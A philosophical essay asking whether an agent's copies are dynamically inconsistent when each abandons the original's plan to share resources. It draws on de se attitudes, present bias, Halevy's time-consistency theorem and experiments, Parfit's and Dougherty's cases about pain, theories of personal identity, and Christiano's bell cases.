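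Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attack Perry's argument with a parody in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), which Ninan retells in *De Se Attitudes and Action* (2019). A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. His new belief about Superman explains why he stops, which his belief that Clark Kent was making a mess didn't explain. The story has the same structure as Perry's, but the crucial belief isn't about the shopper himself. Cappelen and Dever take this to show that Perry's puzzle is an old one about names, which arises whenever a person doesn't realise that two names refer to the same thing.

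Ofra Magidor reaches a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), where she mainly argues against Lewis's claim that *de se* attitudes require centred worlds. Morgan (2023) illustrates this kind of scepticism with the category "mammals native to Wyoming or France". Its members share important features, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals have them. Sceptics think that whatever first-person thoughts share is likewise common to thoughts in general. Millikan had earlier argued, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), that an agent does not in general need to take account of the relation between an indexical and its referent to act.

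If the sceptics are right about exceptionalism, the original's and A's preferences are both just rankings of uncentred worlds. The original ranks 50 / 50 first and A ranks 100 / 0 first, so their preferences differ. The function u(w, c) would still summarise the three rankings, but none of the agents would have the preference it describes. Saying that A and the original both want "the most for me" would be like saying that two football supporters agree because both want "my team" to win. A would be no more irrational than either supporter, since people are free to want different things. But those who describe the fork as a shift of referent would have to give up the claim that the preference stayed the same.

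Ninan agrees with the sceptics that the supermarket story doesn't isolate anything special about "I", and defends exceptionalism with another of Perry's examples. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear begins to chase Al. Al wants the bear to leave and believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so he rolls up. Betty also wants the bear to leave, and she can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances as Al's, such as "If Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave", but this won't make her roll up. She would roll up if she believed "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", but that belief would be about her, so it would be true in different circumstances. Nobody except Al can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances as his and also motivates the same action.

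Two people can share an ordinary belief and act on it in the same way. If Carl believes that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira and wants to visit the grave, he will go to Elmira. If Diane has the same belief and desire, she will go there too. By this test, the Superman story is also an ordinary case, since a second shopper could share the belief that Superman is making a mess and confront him for the same reason.

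Ninan's argument about beliefs also applies to what the chess players want. A spectator who wants Nina to win is satisfied by the same results as Nina, but doesn't play her moves. Omar wants the opposite result, but his desire to win motivates him as Nina's motivates her. Similarly, B can want what A wants by wanting the most for A, in which case it will hand over its share, or by wanting "the most for me", in which case it will keep it. The copies' common preference for "the most for me" lets us predict that both will refuse to share, and we leave it out if we describe only how each ranks outcomes for A and B by name.

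Ninan presents his conclusion as a plausible hypothesis and leaves open the choice between Lewis's account and Perry's. Both accounts allow that A and the original share a state that explains what each does. Lewis would identify this state with the preference, so the preference survives the fork. On Perry's account the state also survives, but A wants something different from what the original wanted, so someone who uses "preference" to mean what an agent wants can still say that the preference changed.

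## Whether a preference of fixed form can still be inconsistent

On Lewis's account, a copy starts with the same preference as the original because the two have the same state in their heads. This suggests a simple argument for acquitting the forked agent of dynamic inconsistency:

1. What makes a preference the one it is, is its first-person form, for example "I want the most for me".
2. The agent's preference has the same form before and after the fork.
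3. An agent is dynamically inconsistent only if its preference changes.
4. So the forked agent is not dynamically inconsistent.

Those who think preferences are just rankings of uncentred worlds will reject the first step. Others might reject the second, because the form stays the same only if u(w, c) includes everyone who continues the agent. Even if both steps are correct, the argument still needs the claim that inconsistency requires a change of preference, and present bias is a counterexample.

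### A rule that never changes

Suppose an agent gives full weight to a reward it receives today and half weight to a reward on any later day. It can choose either 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31.

| Seen from | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 | 55 | 110 on day 31 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 55 | 100 on day 30 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 110, but on day 30 it takes the 100. It follows the same rule on both days, giving full weight to rewards now and half weight to later ones. Only the day that "now" refers to has changed. This is the textbook case of dynamic inconsistency, so a fixed form is not enough to make a preference consistent.

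The argument seems convincing because "preference" can mean two things, but neither meaning makes all the steps true. If it means the form of the preference, the present-biased agent is inconsistent without any change of preference, so the third step is false. If it means a ranking of dated outcomes, inconsistency does require a change, but then the present-biased agent's ranking has changed by day 30, and the original's ranking changes at the fork.

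A defender could accept that the present-biased agent isn't inconsistent either. This would save the argument, but the agent would still fail to carry out the plan it ranked best, and would still pay on day 0 to keep itself from taking the 100.

A fixed form may even make the inconsistency more serious. Schwarz, in the blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, says that time inconsistency is problematic only when the agent's basic centred preferences don't change. A man who loses his faith and gives up his plan to enter a monastery now cares about different things, and few people would call him inconsistent. A present-biased agent's change of plan can't be explained this way, because the agent's basic centred preferences stay the same. Schwarz is not entirely convinced that time inconsistency is irrational, but if it is, the constancy behind the argument that a fixed form rules out inconsistency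 is part of what is wrong.

### Moving the dates and moving the standpoint

The economist Yoram Halevy has worked out how a fixed form is related to consistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of preferences over dated payments. Suppose that at time t an agent is indifferent between receiving x after a delay of a and receiving y after a delay of b, which we can write as (x, t + a) ∼ (y, t + b). Each property requires this indifference to hold exactly when another one does:

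| Property | What moves from t to t′ | The other indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The dates of both payments | At t, (x, t′ + a) ∼ (y, t′ + b) |
| Time invariance | The dates and the agent's standpoint | At t′, (x, t′ + a) ∼ (y, t′ + b) |
| Time consistency | The agent's standpoint | At t′, (x, t + a) ∼ (y, t + b) |

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose an agent's preferences are time invariant and time consistent, and at time t it is indifferent between two dated payments. If we move the standpoint from t to t′ and shift the payment dates by the same amount, the agent stays indifferent, by time invariance. If we then move only the standpoint back to t, it stays indifferent, by time consistency. Together, these steps shift only the payment dates, so the agent's preferences are stationary. The other two proofs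 work in the same way.

Time invariance is the formal version of keeping a fixed form. The present-biased agent's preferences are time invariant but not stationary, since it takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow but prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. By Halevy's theorem, non-stationary preferences can be time invariant or time consistent, but not both, so this agent's fixed form guarantees that it is inconsistent.

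Groups face the same trade-off. Some economists had concluded that a group's preferences will generally be time inconsistent unless one member dictates them. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that preferences no single member dictates can't be stationary, but can be time consistent if they aren't time invariant, so the group can stick to its plans if the form of its preferences changes over time.

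Schwarz objects that Halevy's theorem depends on a hidden assumption that the preference between two dated goods is independent of what the agent gets before and after. Halevy denies making this assumption. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want a glass today. You also know that you will drink wine in nine days, so you don't want any in ten. These preferences aren't stationary, but you don't disagree with your later self about day ten. By the theorem, you must therefore violate time invariance, and you do, because on day ten you won't want wine "now", even though your basic taste for wine hasn't changed.

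If outcomes include everything the agent receives, past and future, your preferences about wine keep their form and you remain consistent. Defining outcomes this way matters for judging real people, but it doesn't make the present-biased agent consistent. Even if that agent receives nothing except the 100 or the 110, it will change its mind on day 30. The definition also doesn't change the case of dividing 100 units, because each outcome there already specifies what both copies receive.

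### What Halevy's students did

Halevy also measured how often the three properties occur together. The subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whose tutorials met every week, so collecting a later payment took no extra trouble. In week 0, students chose repeatedly between $100 and some amount from $99 to $110 a week later. In one list they would receive the $100 immediately, and in another, in week 4. In week 4, they chose again between $100 immediately and another amount a week later, without seeing their earlier answers. A coin toss decided whether the old or the new choice about weeks 4 and 5 would count. Similar lists offered $10, and Halevy paid most students according to those.

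For each list, Halevy recorded the smallest delayed payment a student would accept. A textbook present-biased student might want $108 to wait one week starting now, but only $103 to wait from week 4 to week 5. Once week 4 arrived, the student would want $108 again. The student's preferences have the same form at both times, since the price of an immediate one-week wait is still $108, but the student no longer accepts the $103.

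Halevy ran a second experiment in case students had repeated their earlier answers only to hedge against the coin toss. These students didn't know in week 0 that they would face the same kind of choice again five weeks later, and only their later choices determined their payment for that period. The results for the $100 lists were similar:

| Properties of the student's choices | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
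|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariant only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationary only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistent only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the first experiment, 48% of students were time consistent, or 60% if we ignore differences of a single step on the list. Of the 53 students whose preferences were time invariant, meaning that they kept a fixed form, 41 were consistent, compared with 15 of the other 64. The acquittal argument would be a fair rule of thumb for these students, but 12 of them changed their choice even though their preferences kept the same form.

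Only 3 of those 12 were present-biased in the textbook way, compared with 5 of the 6 in the second experiment. Halevy takes the results as evidence against the view that present bias is the main source of time inconsistency. The argument that a fixed form rules out inconsistency fails even if few people have inconsistent preferences of fixed form, because it allows no exceptions.

The 15 students who were only time consistent did the reverse. They kept their plan while the form of their preferences changed. Halevy suggests that some of them may not have trusted the experimenter at first. In week 0, such a student would take the money immediately rather than wait, but would plan to wait from week 4 to week 5, expecting that an experimenter who was still paying in week 4 would also pay in week 5. If the experimenter was still paying in week 4, the student would then wait as planned.

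### The same trade-off between copies

A copy that carried out the original's plan would resemble these students, because it would have to stop wanting the most for "me". Halevy doesn't discuss copies, so the following derivation is new.

Let V(mine, other's) be the value that a copy places on a division of the 100 units. If both copies have the same first-person form, they use the same function V. Now suppose they also rank all divisions alike, and compare any division with its mirror image:

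| | A gets *a*, B gets *b* | A gets *b*, B gets *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Value to copy A | V(*a*, *b*) | V(*b*, *a*) |
| Value to copy B | V(*b*, *a*) | V(*a*, *b*) |

If V(*a*, *b*) were larger than V(*b*, *a*), each copy would prefer the division that gives it *a* and the other copy *b*. If it were smaller, each would prefer the reverse. Since the copies agree, the two values must be equal, so V has to treat the two shares symmetrically. A selfish form doesn't do this. With the square-root values, V(100, 0) is 10 and V(0, 100) is 0. Two copies with the same selfish form therefore can't agree about every division.

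Sharing a form here corresponds to time invariance, agreement to time consistency, and symmetry to stationarity. Again, any two imply the third. If the copies share a form and it is symmetric, each division has the same value for both copies, so they agree. If they agree and each treats the shares symmetrically, which share is "mine" makes no difference, so their forms must rank every pair of shares in the same order.

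A preference can be symmetric without being kind. Two copies that cared only about the size of the larger share, whoever received it, would agree that 100 / 0 and 0 / 100 were the best divisions. Copies can also agree without symmetry if their preferences have different forms. Paul's copies agree because they both care about whoever fits a description of A, so A counts only its own share and B counts only A's.

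Given a fixed selfish form, A and B rank the divisions differently, so at least one of them must disagree with the original's ranking. This is true whatever the original wanted, even if it identified with only one copy.

An agent can value sooner rewards more and remain time consistent if its weights shrink by a constant proportion per period, as in Strotz's harmony case. No similar weighting makes copies agree on every choice if each favours itself. For example, if each counts the other's share at half weight, A prefers an 80 / 20 division and B prefers 20 / 80. Partial concern can still be enough for a particular choice. In the gift choice, A will give B the 2 units if it counts B's pleasure at more than half the value of its own.

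### Pain that is over

Present bias concerns rewards that are still to come, but most people also care less about pain once it is in the past. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember the previous day. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Both are painful because the surgeon can't use anaesthetics, and the hospital gives patients a drug afterwards to make them forget. While a nurse checks which patient he is, Parfit hopes he has already suffered for ten hours. He thinks most of us would hope the same and wouldn't call this irrational.

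Two days earlier, the same person would have preferred the one-hour operation. His preference can keep the form "as little pain as possible still ahead of me" while his ranking of the two operations reverses.

Parfit used the example against the theory that a rational person cares only about his own good, and equally about every part of his life, so that it matters who feels a pain but not when. He argued that if reasons for acting can depend on who the agent is, they can also depend on when the agent acts. After the fork, a copy's preferences depend on which copy it is, while present-biased preferences depend on the time. Someone who excuses A for favouring A therefore needs a reason not to excuse the agent on day 30 for favouring day 30. The comparison alone doesn't settle whether we should excuse both or neither.

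A change of mind about past pain can affect what someone does, even though nobody can change the past. Dougherty (2011) constructs such a case in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*. On Monday, a patient learns that she has an equal chance of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. She will forget any surgery she has on Tuesday. She is also risk-averse, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

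On Monday the late course is the better outcome, because three hours of pain is less than five, so she takes a pill that shortens Thursday's pain on the early course and lengthens it on the late one. On Wednesday she doesn't know whether she had surgery the day before. By then only Thursday's pain matters to her, so the early course is now the better outcome, and she takes a second pill with roughly the opposite effects.

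| Course | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29 minutes less | 30 minutes more | 1 minute more |
| Late | 31 minutes more | 30 minutes less | 1 minute more |

Whichever course she is on, she suffers an extra minute of pain and gains nothing. She would take both pills even if she knew the whole sequence from the start, because each day she prefers to take that day's pill, whatever she does on the other day. Dougherty points out that her Monday and Wednesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish copies can face the same problem, except that one copy can't be sure of sharing the other's loss.

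One reply is that the patient's only problem is that she can't commit on Monday to refusing Wednesday's pill, which would avoid the loss. Dougherty answers that this reply would also excuse someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. A trader can charge this person for a series of swaps that ends with the flavour they started with, and philosophers usually take this as evidence that such preferences are irrational.

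Another reply, in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023), is that the bias towards the future may be acceptable on its own and cause trouble only when combined with strong risk aversion. Each of the ice-cream preferences is also harmless on its own. In the paper's study, 75 philosophy students considered a version of Dougherty's case. Although 92% preferred the late course at the start, the study found no evidence that most people would take either pill, or that taking one was associated with taking the other. This suggests that few people are at risk of such a loss, but it is weak evidence about the bias itself, because someone who has the bias but doesn't mind risk would have no reason to take Wednesday's pill.

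Dougherty concludes, hesitantly, that the bias towards the future is irrational. His later paper, *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), argues for the same conclusion without the pills, on the grounds that a rational person's exchange rate between an experience and other goods should not depend on whether the experience is past or future. Greene also rejects the bias towards the future, along with present bias, in *Rationality and Success* (2013). He reports that economists often permit both biases as long as they don't lead to dynamic inconsistency, while most philosophers condemn a bias towards the near future but accept one towards the future over the past.

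Given this disagreement, we cannot safely infer that a fork is irrational just because it involves inconsistency. Present bias shows that a preference of fixed form can be inconsistent. The hospital cases show that people often see nothing wrong with such a preference, at least until it leaves them worse off.

### One later self or two

Dougherty considers the defence that rationality may only require preferences to be consistent at a single time, since a person who is liberal in youth and conservative in middle age isn't irrational. He replies that the conservative no longer endorses the old views, whereas the patient in his example endorses both of her rankings, each for its own day. Like the patient, copy A can endorse both preferences. A can agree that the original was right to hope for sharing, given that both copies would continue the original, and also think that A is right to keep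 everything now.

But in his reply, Dougherty assumes that the patient is one agent from Monday to Wednesday. He concedes that the more we think of her as a different agent each day, the less reason there is to demand that her preferences match, because failing to share someone else's preferences isn't irrational. He finds this view of ordinary people implausible. The view is much more plausible for copies, and the best answers to the comparison with present bias depend on it.

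One such answer is that the present-biased agent has only one later self, who is worse off because of his own impatience. By taking 100 on day 30, he gives up 110 the next day. When A keeps the 1 unit, A loses nothing, and B misses out on 2. The present-biased agent also changes his mind for only one day, while A will never return to the original's ranking. On day 29 the agent still wants to wait, and on day 31 he will wish he had, unless he gives yesterday's reward more weight than today's.

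A second answer is that A and B want incompatible things at the same moment, and a requirement to be consistent over time doesn't apply to a disagreement between two individuals. But the timing seems to matter less than the number of later selves. Suppose a machine creates A on Monday and B on Friday, and A makes the gift choice on Wednesday. B doesn't exist yet, so there is no simultaneous conflict, but A still keeps the unit that the original wanted it to give up. If A isn't being inconsistent here, it must be because A isn't the original's only later self.

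Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, compared discounting to forking in a reply to Dai's 2023 list of open problems. She described both as disagreements about values between copies of oneself, which exist at different times in discounting and in different places after a fork. She allowed that humans may have such conflicting values, but argued that rational agents should be able to negotiate with their copies until they become a single coherent agent. In her formal theory, agents can care only about their own observations, but coexisting copies still value each other symmetrically. Copies whose preferences have the same form must value each other this way if they are to agree about every outcome.

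Negotiation, however, seems to help the present-biased agent more than the copy. Suppose he will face the choice between 100 and 110 every month. If he starts a policy of waiting on day 30, he gives up 100 now for a reward he values at 55, so he loses 45. But he values each later occasion on which he waits at 55 instead of 50, a gain of 5. If he expects at least ten more such choices, and waiting now is the only way to ensure that he will wait later, the policy is worthwhile even by his day-30 valuation. In the gift choice, A has no comparable reason to give, because only A ever chooses and B has nothing to offer in return.

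## Whether the copies are the same agent as the original

Copy A's best defence is that the earlier preference wasn't its own. Dynamic inconsistency is a relation between one agent's preferences at two times. If neither copy is the original, then A and the original are different agents, and when A keeps what the original wanted it to share, A and the original merely disagree, as A and B do. This defence applies whether or not the preference kept its first-person form, but it assumes that neither copy is the original, which philosophers of personal identity dispute.

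### What happens to someone who divides

In "Personal Identity", Parfit (1971) discusses an operation that the philosopher David Wiggins imagined. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, and both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit considers three accounts of what happened to the man.

Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body. People have lived on with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, and it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could kill him. Nothing could make him one of the two resulting people instead of the other, because the halves are exactly alike. It is also hard to say that he survives as both, because the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other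 if they met. If they fought a duel, we would have to ask whether three people were fighting, and whether a fatal shot was both a murder and a suicide.

Parfit allows that one person can have two streams of thought for a while. He imagines disconnecting the halves of his brain near the end of a maths exam, working on a different calculation with each hand, and then reuniting his mind to write out the better answer. Both streams are his, because he has one body and the division is brief. If A and B were two such streams, A would have a selfish reason to care how B was doing, since A would soon be part of the person who remembered both. Because a fork is permanent, A does not have this reason to care about B.

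Parfit proposes that we stop describing such cases in terms of identity. He sketches a criterion on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if the two are psychologically continuous and no one else alive at the same time as the later person is continuous with the earlier one in the same way. Neither copy meets this criterion after a fork, because the other copy is equally continuous with the original. But Parfit argues that the original person's relation to each copy still contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles one's remaining years as death. The only difference is that after a division the extra years run concurrently.

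Parfit therefore supports the claim that neither copy is the original, but he also makes that claim a weaker excuse. He argues that even intentions can carry over when a person divides. A man can't make someone else do something just by intending it, but he can do this with his successors, because they wake up with his intentions. He might intend for one of them to continue his career and for the other to try something new. Parfit calls these q-intentions, and they differ from ordinary intentions in that someone else may carry them out.

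A q-intention works only if the successor that inherits it doesn't change its mind. In Parfit's example, a man torn between duty and desire can't escape his dilemma by assigning duty to one successor and desire to the other, because the successor assigned duty would wake up facing the same dilemma. The egoist in the gift choice has a similar difficulty. As the chooser, it may intend to give B the 2 units, but A will wake up with both that intention and the egoism that defeats it.

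### Two people who were there all along

Lewis gave a different answer in *Survival and Identity* (1976). Parfit explains in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that Lewis thought of a person as a series of stages, each being the person during a short period. Two people can share their early stages and have separate later ones, as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. On this account, A and B both existed before the fork, and we counted them as one only because nothing yet distinguished them.

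A's excuse then fails, because A existed before the fork and wanted the copies to share, and no longer does. The same is true of B.

Replying to Parfit in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) asks what the two people could have wanted before the fork, while they shared a stage. That stage did the thinking for both, so it couldn't want one thing on A's behalf and another on B's. If they knew about the fork, they couldn't simply think "let me survive", because "me" would have to pick out one of them. Their wish had to be plural, either "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive".

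Lewis thinks the first wish is closer to what people ordinarily want. He takes an example from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which a machine records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. The person who has the accident still dies. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this arrangement mainly wants at least one of the people who share their present stage to survive.

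Lewis discusses only survival, but we can extend his distinction to our running examples. An original that wants at least one copy to do well considers only how well the better-off copy does, while one that wants all its copies to do well considers only the worse-off copy. The original in the earlier sections instead added together the value of each copy's outcome.

| What the original counts | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | A keeps 1 | A gives B 2 |
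|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better-off copy | 10.00 | 7.07 | 1 | 2 |
| The worse-off copy | 0.00 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copies, added | 10.00 | 14.14 | 1 | 2 |

Only an original that adds up its copies' values wants the copies to share in both examples. An original that counts only the worse-off copy's value is indifferent in the gift choice, because one copy gets nothing either way.

On Lewis's account, a want can change from "let us do well" to "let me do well" and keep the same form, despite the change of pronoun. Lewis treats the stage as the subject of a first-person want, and suggests that it wants the survival of some person it belongs to. Before the fork, the stage belongs to two people. Afterwards each stage belongs to one, so a want of the same form concerns that person alone. The selfish function's clause about everyone who continues the centre has a similar effect. On this account,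 then, A is the same person as before and has a want of the same form, but ranks the divisions differently. The present-biased agent is in the same position. A could avoid the charge of dynamic inconsistency only by claiming that the agent is the stage and not the person, which would make each moment of a life a separate agent and excuse present bias too.

Parfit objects to this way of counting people. Suppose A dies soon after the fork and B lives for many years. Lewis has to say that A had what matters in survival, because A's early stages are connected to B's later ones, but Parfit replies that B is the wrong person. He also finds it strange to count someone who is now just like any ordinary person as two people, only because of what will happen later. It is like saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. On Lewis's account, if the copying machine breaks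 down, there was only one person all along. This dependence on later events is a reason to doubt the account, though we also have to wait for later events to know whether a plan failed.

### Bodies and closest continuers

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person can't survive without the same body. In his argument, as Parfit retells it, a man alive today is psychologically continuous with Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. We might say that this man was Fawkes. If there were two such men, we couldn't say it of both, even though we'd have the same grounds as before. Williams thought we shouldn't make an important judgment in one case and deny it in another unless our grounds differ in an important way, so he concluded that even the one man isn't Fawkes. On this view, a copy in a new body is never the original, even if no other copy exists.

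Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a later person is the original if they continue the original closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. On this view, neither A nor B is the original, because they are equally close. If the machine had made B a slightly worse copy, A would have been the original. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that Nozick's view rules out fission for persons but allows it for human beings, which may make "person" seem a merely practical notion. Slors defends the view as an externalist metaphysical theory, on which a person's identity can depend partly on facts outside that person, such as whether a rival exists.

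Parfit accepts Williams's principle but draws the opposite conclusion. The original is psychologically continuous with each successor whether there is one or two, so he argues that we should attach importance to this continuity rather than to identity. This also seems right for accusations of inconsistency. Whether we criticise A shouldn't depend on a fact that makes no other difference to how A is related to the original.

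### An impatient agent who forks

Suppose the present-biased agent plans on day 0 to turn down 100 on day 30 and wait for 110 on day 31, and forks on day 10. Each copy will have its own choice between the two amounts, so neither can gain at the other's expense. On day 30, A takes the 100. If inconsistency required the planner and the chooser to be the same agent, and neither copy was the original, A would only be disagreeing with another agent. Forking would then remove the agent's inconsistency without making it any more patient.

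Deleting a copy makes the problem worse. If the machine deletes B before B wakes up, A never has a rival, so A is the original by Parfit's criterion and taking the 100 is an ordinary case of dynamic inconsistency. If B is awake for one minute before the machine deletes it, A has had a rival and fails the criterion, so the same choice twenty days later is only a disagreement, though A may not know that B existed.

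Requiring a single agent to hold both preferences is therefore too strict if "single agent" means strict identity. A better requirement is that the later agent has the relation to the earlier one that matters in survival, which includes inheriting its plans. The impatient copy meets this requirement, and it spoils a plan made for its own benefit. In the gift choice, A meets it too, but the plan A spoils would have benefited B. Any excuse A has must come from this difference.

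### Who cares about whom

The original cares about both copies, but neither copy cares about the other. In an argument about copies in parallel worlds, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that people tend to conflate two claims. The weak claim is that a person values each of his possible future selves. The strong claim is that one of these future selves values another. The conflict over sharing arises when the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false. The commenter also described someone who denies the weak claim and would accept $100 for the instant, painless death of one future self, because his mind would continue in the other. He has the kind of wish that Lewis thought most of us have.

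Parfit specifies that a chain of psychological continuity must run in one direction of time, so one chain leads from the original to A and another to B, but none leads from A to B. Selfish concern would follow the same pattern if it followed psychological continuity. The copies can share a past self without being the same self as each other. Perry (1972) makes a similar point about two people in a hospital who both have a claim to be the patient Jones. One is lying down and the other is sitting up, and they are thinking about different people, so they aren't the same person.

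Identity fits the pattern badly because it normally holds in both directions. If A and B were each identical to the original, they would be identical to each other. *Asymmetric personal identity* makes a case for identity that holds in only one direction, but concedes that the idea might seem logically absurd. There is no such logical problem with caring about someone who doesn't care about you.

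The same pattern often occurs in families. Suppose a parent has an estate of 100 units and wants two children to share it, while each child wants all of it. If everyone values a share at its square root, the numbers are the same as for the fork. The parent trusts the elder child to divide the estate, then dies, and the child keeps it all. Someone whose welfare the parent cared about has defeated the parent's best plan, but nobody has been inconsistent. This pattern of concern is enough to produce a conflict under any theory of identity, but not to make anyone dynamically inconsistent.

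The fork does differ from the family case in ways that count against A. Unlike the elder child, who never wanted an equal division, A remembers wanting one and deciding on it. The original also formed the intention that A woke up with, while the parent could only ask the child to share. A's refusal is therefore more like abandoning a resolution than disobeying a parent, though only B loses by it.

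### Changing the details of the fork

If the conflict depended on identity, A would disagree with the original in the cases where A counts as the original and not in the others, or the other way round. Neither is true of these versions of the division of 100 units:

| Version of the fork | Is A the original? Parfit's criterion | Lewis | Nozick | Same-body view | Does A reject the original's favourite division? |
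|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies have new bodies | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A has the original body, B a new one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A has the original body, and the original cared only about A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both copies have new bodies, and the machine deletes B soon after it wakes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

In the second version, A is the original on both Nozick's view and the same-body view, so A has changed its ranking, while B is a new agent that merely disagrees. But both copies remember wanting to share, and both now refuse for the same reason. On these views, a copy that woke up not knowing whether it was A or B would have to inspect its body to find out whether it was being inconsistent.

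An original that cared only about the copy in its own body would want 100 / 0 from the start. A wants this too, so their preferences don't conflict. B wants 0 / 100, though it may remember wanting A to get everything. On Lewis's account, the original's preference can't have been purely self-interested, because the stage that had it belonged to B as much as to A.

Deleting B also removes the conflict. If the original knows that B will be deleted before it can use its share, it will want A to have all 100 units, and A will agree. If the original didn't foresee the deletion, it may have hoped for an equal division, but only if both copies were alive. A then changes its mind because it has learned that B was deleted, which is harmless even if A isn't strictly the original.

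### If identity is a matter of degree or convention

Parfit thinks that we can choose to call a later individual either "me" or "one of my future selves" without making a mistake. He compares this to the question of whether England was the same nation after 1066. As Parfit (1973) explains, once we know how the Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of the people and the political system, there is nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived. Parfit (1993) still describes a person's identity in a case of division as indeterminate.

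If identity is up to us and inconsistency requires identity, then we could clear A of inconsistency by choosing different words. Parfit describes a similar mistake about death. Someone regards his division as death because we chose to say that he is neither of the resulting people, yet he admits that we could have chosen to call him one of them, and that he then wouldn't have regarded it as death. Parfit finds this attitude hard even to understand. It would be just as strange to criticise A under one convention and excuse A under another, when A inherited the same plan and did the same thing with it in both cases.

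Treating the relation between copy and original as a matter of degree is more useful here than settling it by convention. Parfit distinguishes psychological continuity, which requires only overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, from connectedness, which requires direct links and comes in degrees. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he argues that it can't be irrational to care less about one's distant future on the grounds that less of what one is now will survive into it. If the demand for consistency also weakens as connectedness declines, it is strongest on A just after the fork, when A still has all the original's memories and character traits. A copy that keeps the 1 unit a minute after waking would then have less excuse than a man of seventy who breaks a resolution he made at thirty.

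The excuse would become stronger as the copies changed or divided again. Parfit imagines beings that reproduce by dividing, and says that one of them may be as distant from a descendant four divisions later as a person is from a great-great-grandson. We wouldn't call such a descendant inconsistent for ignoring its ancestor's plans.

Duplication might still weaken the demand on A. In a note to his reply to Lewis, Parfit considers the reaction that division threatens a person's integrity because it brings too much, even though neither successor lacks anything. He thinks this is defensible only if it means that division isn't quite as good as ordinary survival. He suggests that being married twice may not be quite as good as being married once, but that it is absurd to say it amounts to being single. By the same reasoning, A might be slightly less than a full successor to the original but would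 still be far more than a stranger.

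## Whether each copy has only learned which one it is

A copy that changes its mind after the fork can say that its values are the same and that it has only learned which copy it is. Similarly, a traveller who can't tell which of two identical suitcases is hers wants the porter to handle both with care. Once she reads the labels, she stops worrying about the other one, and nobody thinks her values have changed. On this account, the agent cared about "me" both before and after the fork, but beforehand it didn't know which copy "me" would be. It wanted the copies to share because it might turn out to be either one, and copy A lost that reason when it found out that it was A. A can give this excuse even if it is a full successor to the original.

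### A bell in one of two cities

Paul Christiano's 2022 essay examines the excuse that each copy has only learned which one it is, using a sequence of cases about himself. In the first, at 7:00 a.m., Paul thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8:00. If someone has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it is the Paul in the world where the bell rings or the one in the world where it doesn't. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather the other Paul stubbed his toe. This change in preference seems harmless, because Paul can say that he has only learned which world is real.

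In the second case, a machine duplicates Paul at seven and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Until eight, each copy cares equally about the happiness of the Paul in the city with the bell and the Paul in the silent city. Once a copy hears the bell, he cares far more about the Paul in the city with the bell. He can still say that he always cared about himself and was unsure which Paul he was, but he can't say that he has learned which world is real, since both Pauls exist in the same world.

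In the third case, Paul is about to be copied and knows exactly what will happen. He is still one man in one place, and he cares about both of the people who will continue him. Some time between the copying and the bell, his concern narrows to one of them. Christiano sees little way to avoid concluding that this is inconsistent.

Someone could still reply that Paul cared only about himself all along and didn't know which copy he was going to become. Christiano finds this very unpersuasive, because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about who "I" will be. He regards what remains of the dispute as semantic. The traveller's ignorance is different, because she had packed one of the suitcases, so it was already hers before she read the label. Before the fork, we could list every fact about the two future bodies, their memories and how the machine will make them, and nothing on the list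 would single out one copy as the one Paul becomes.

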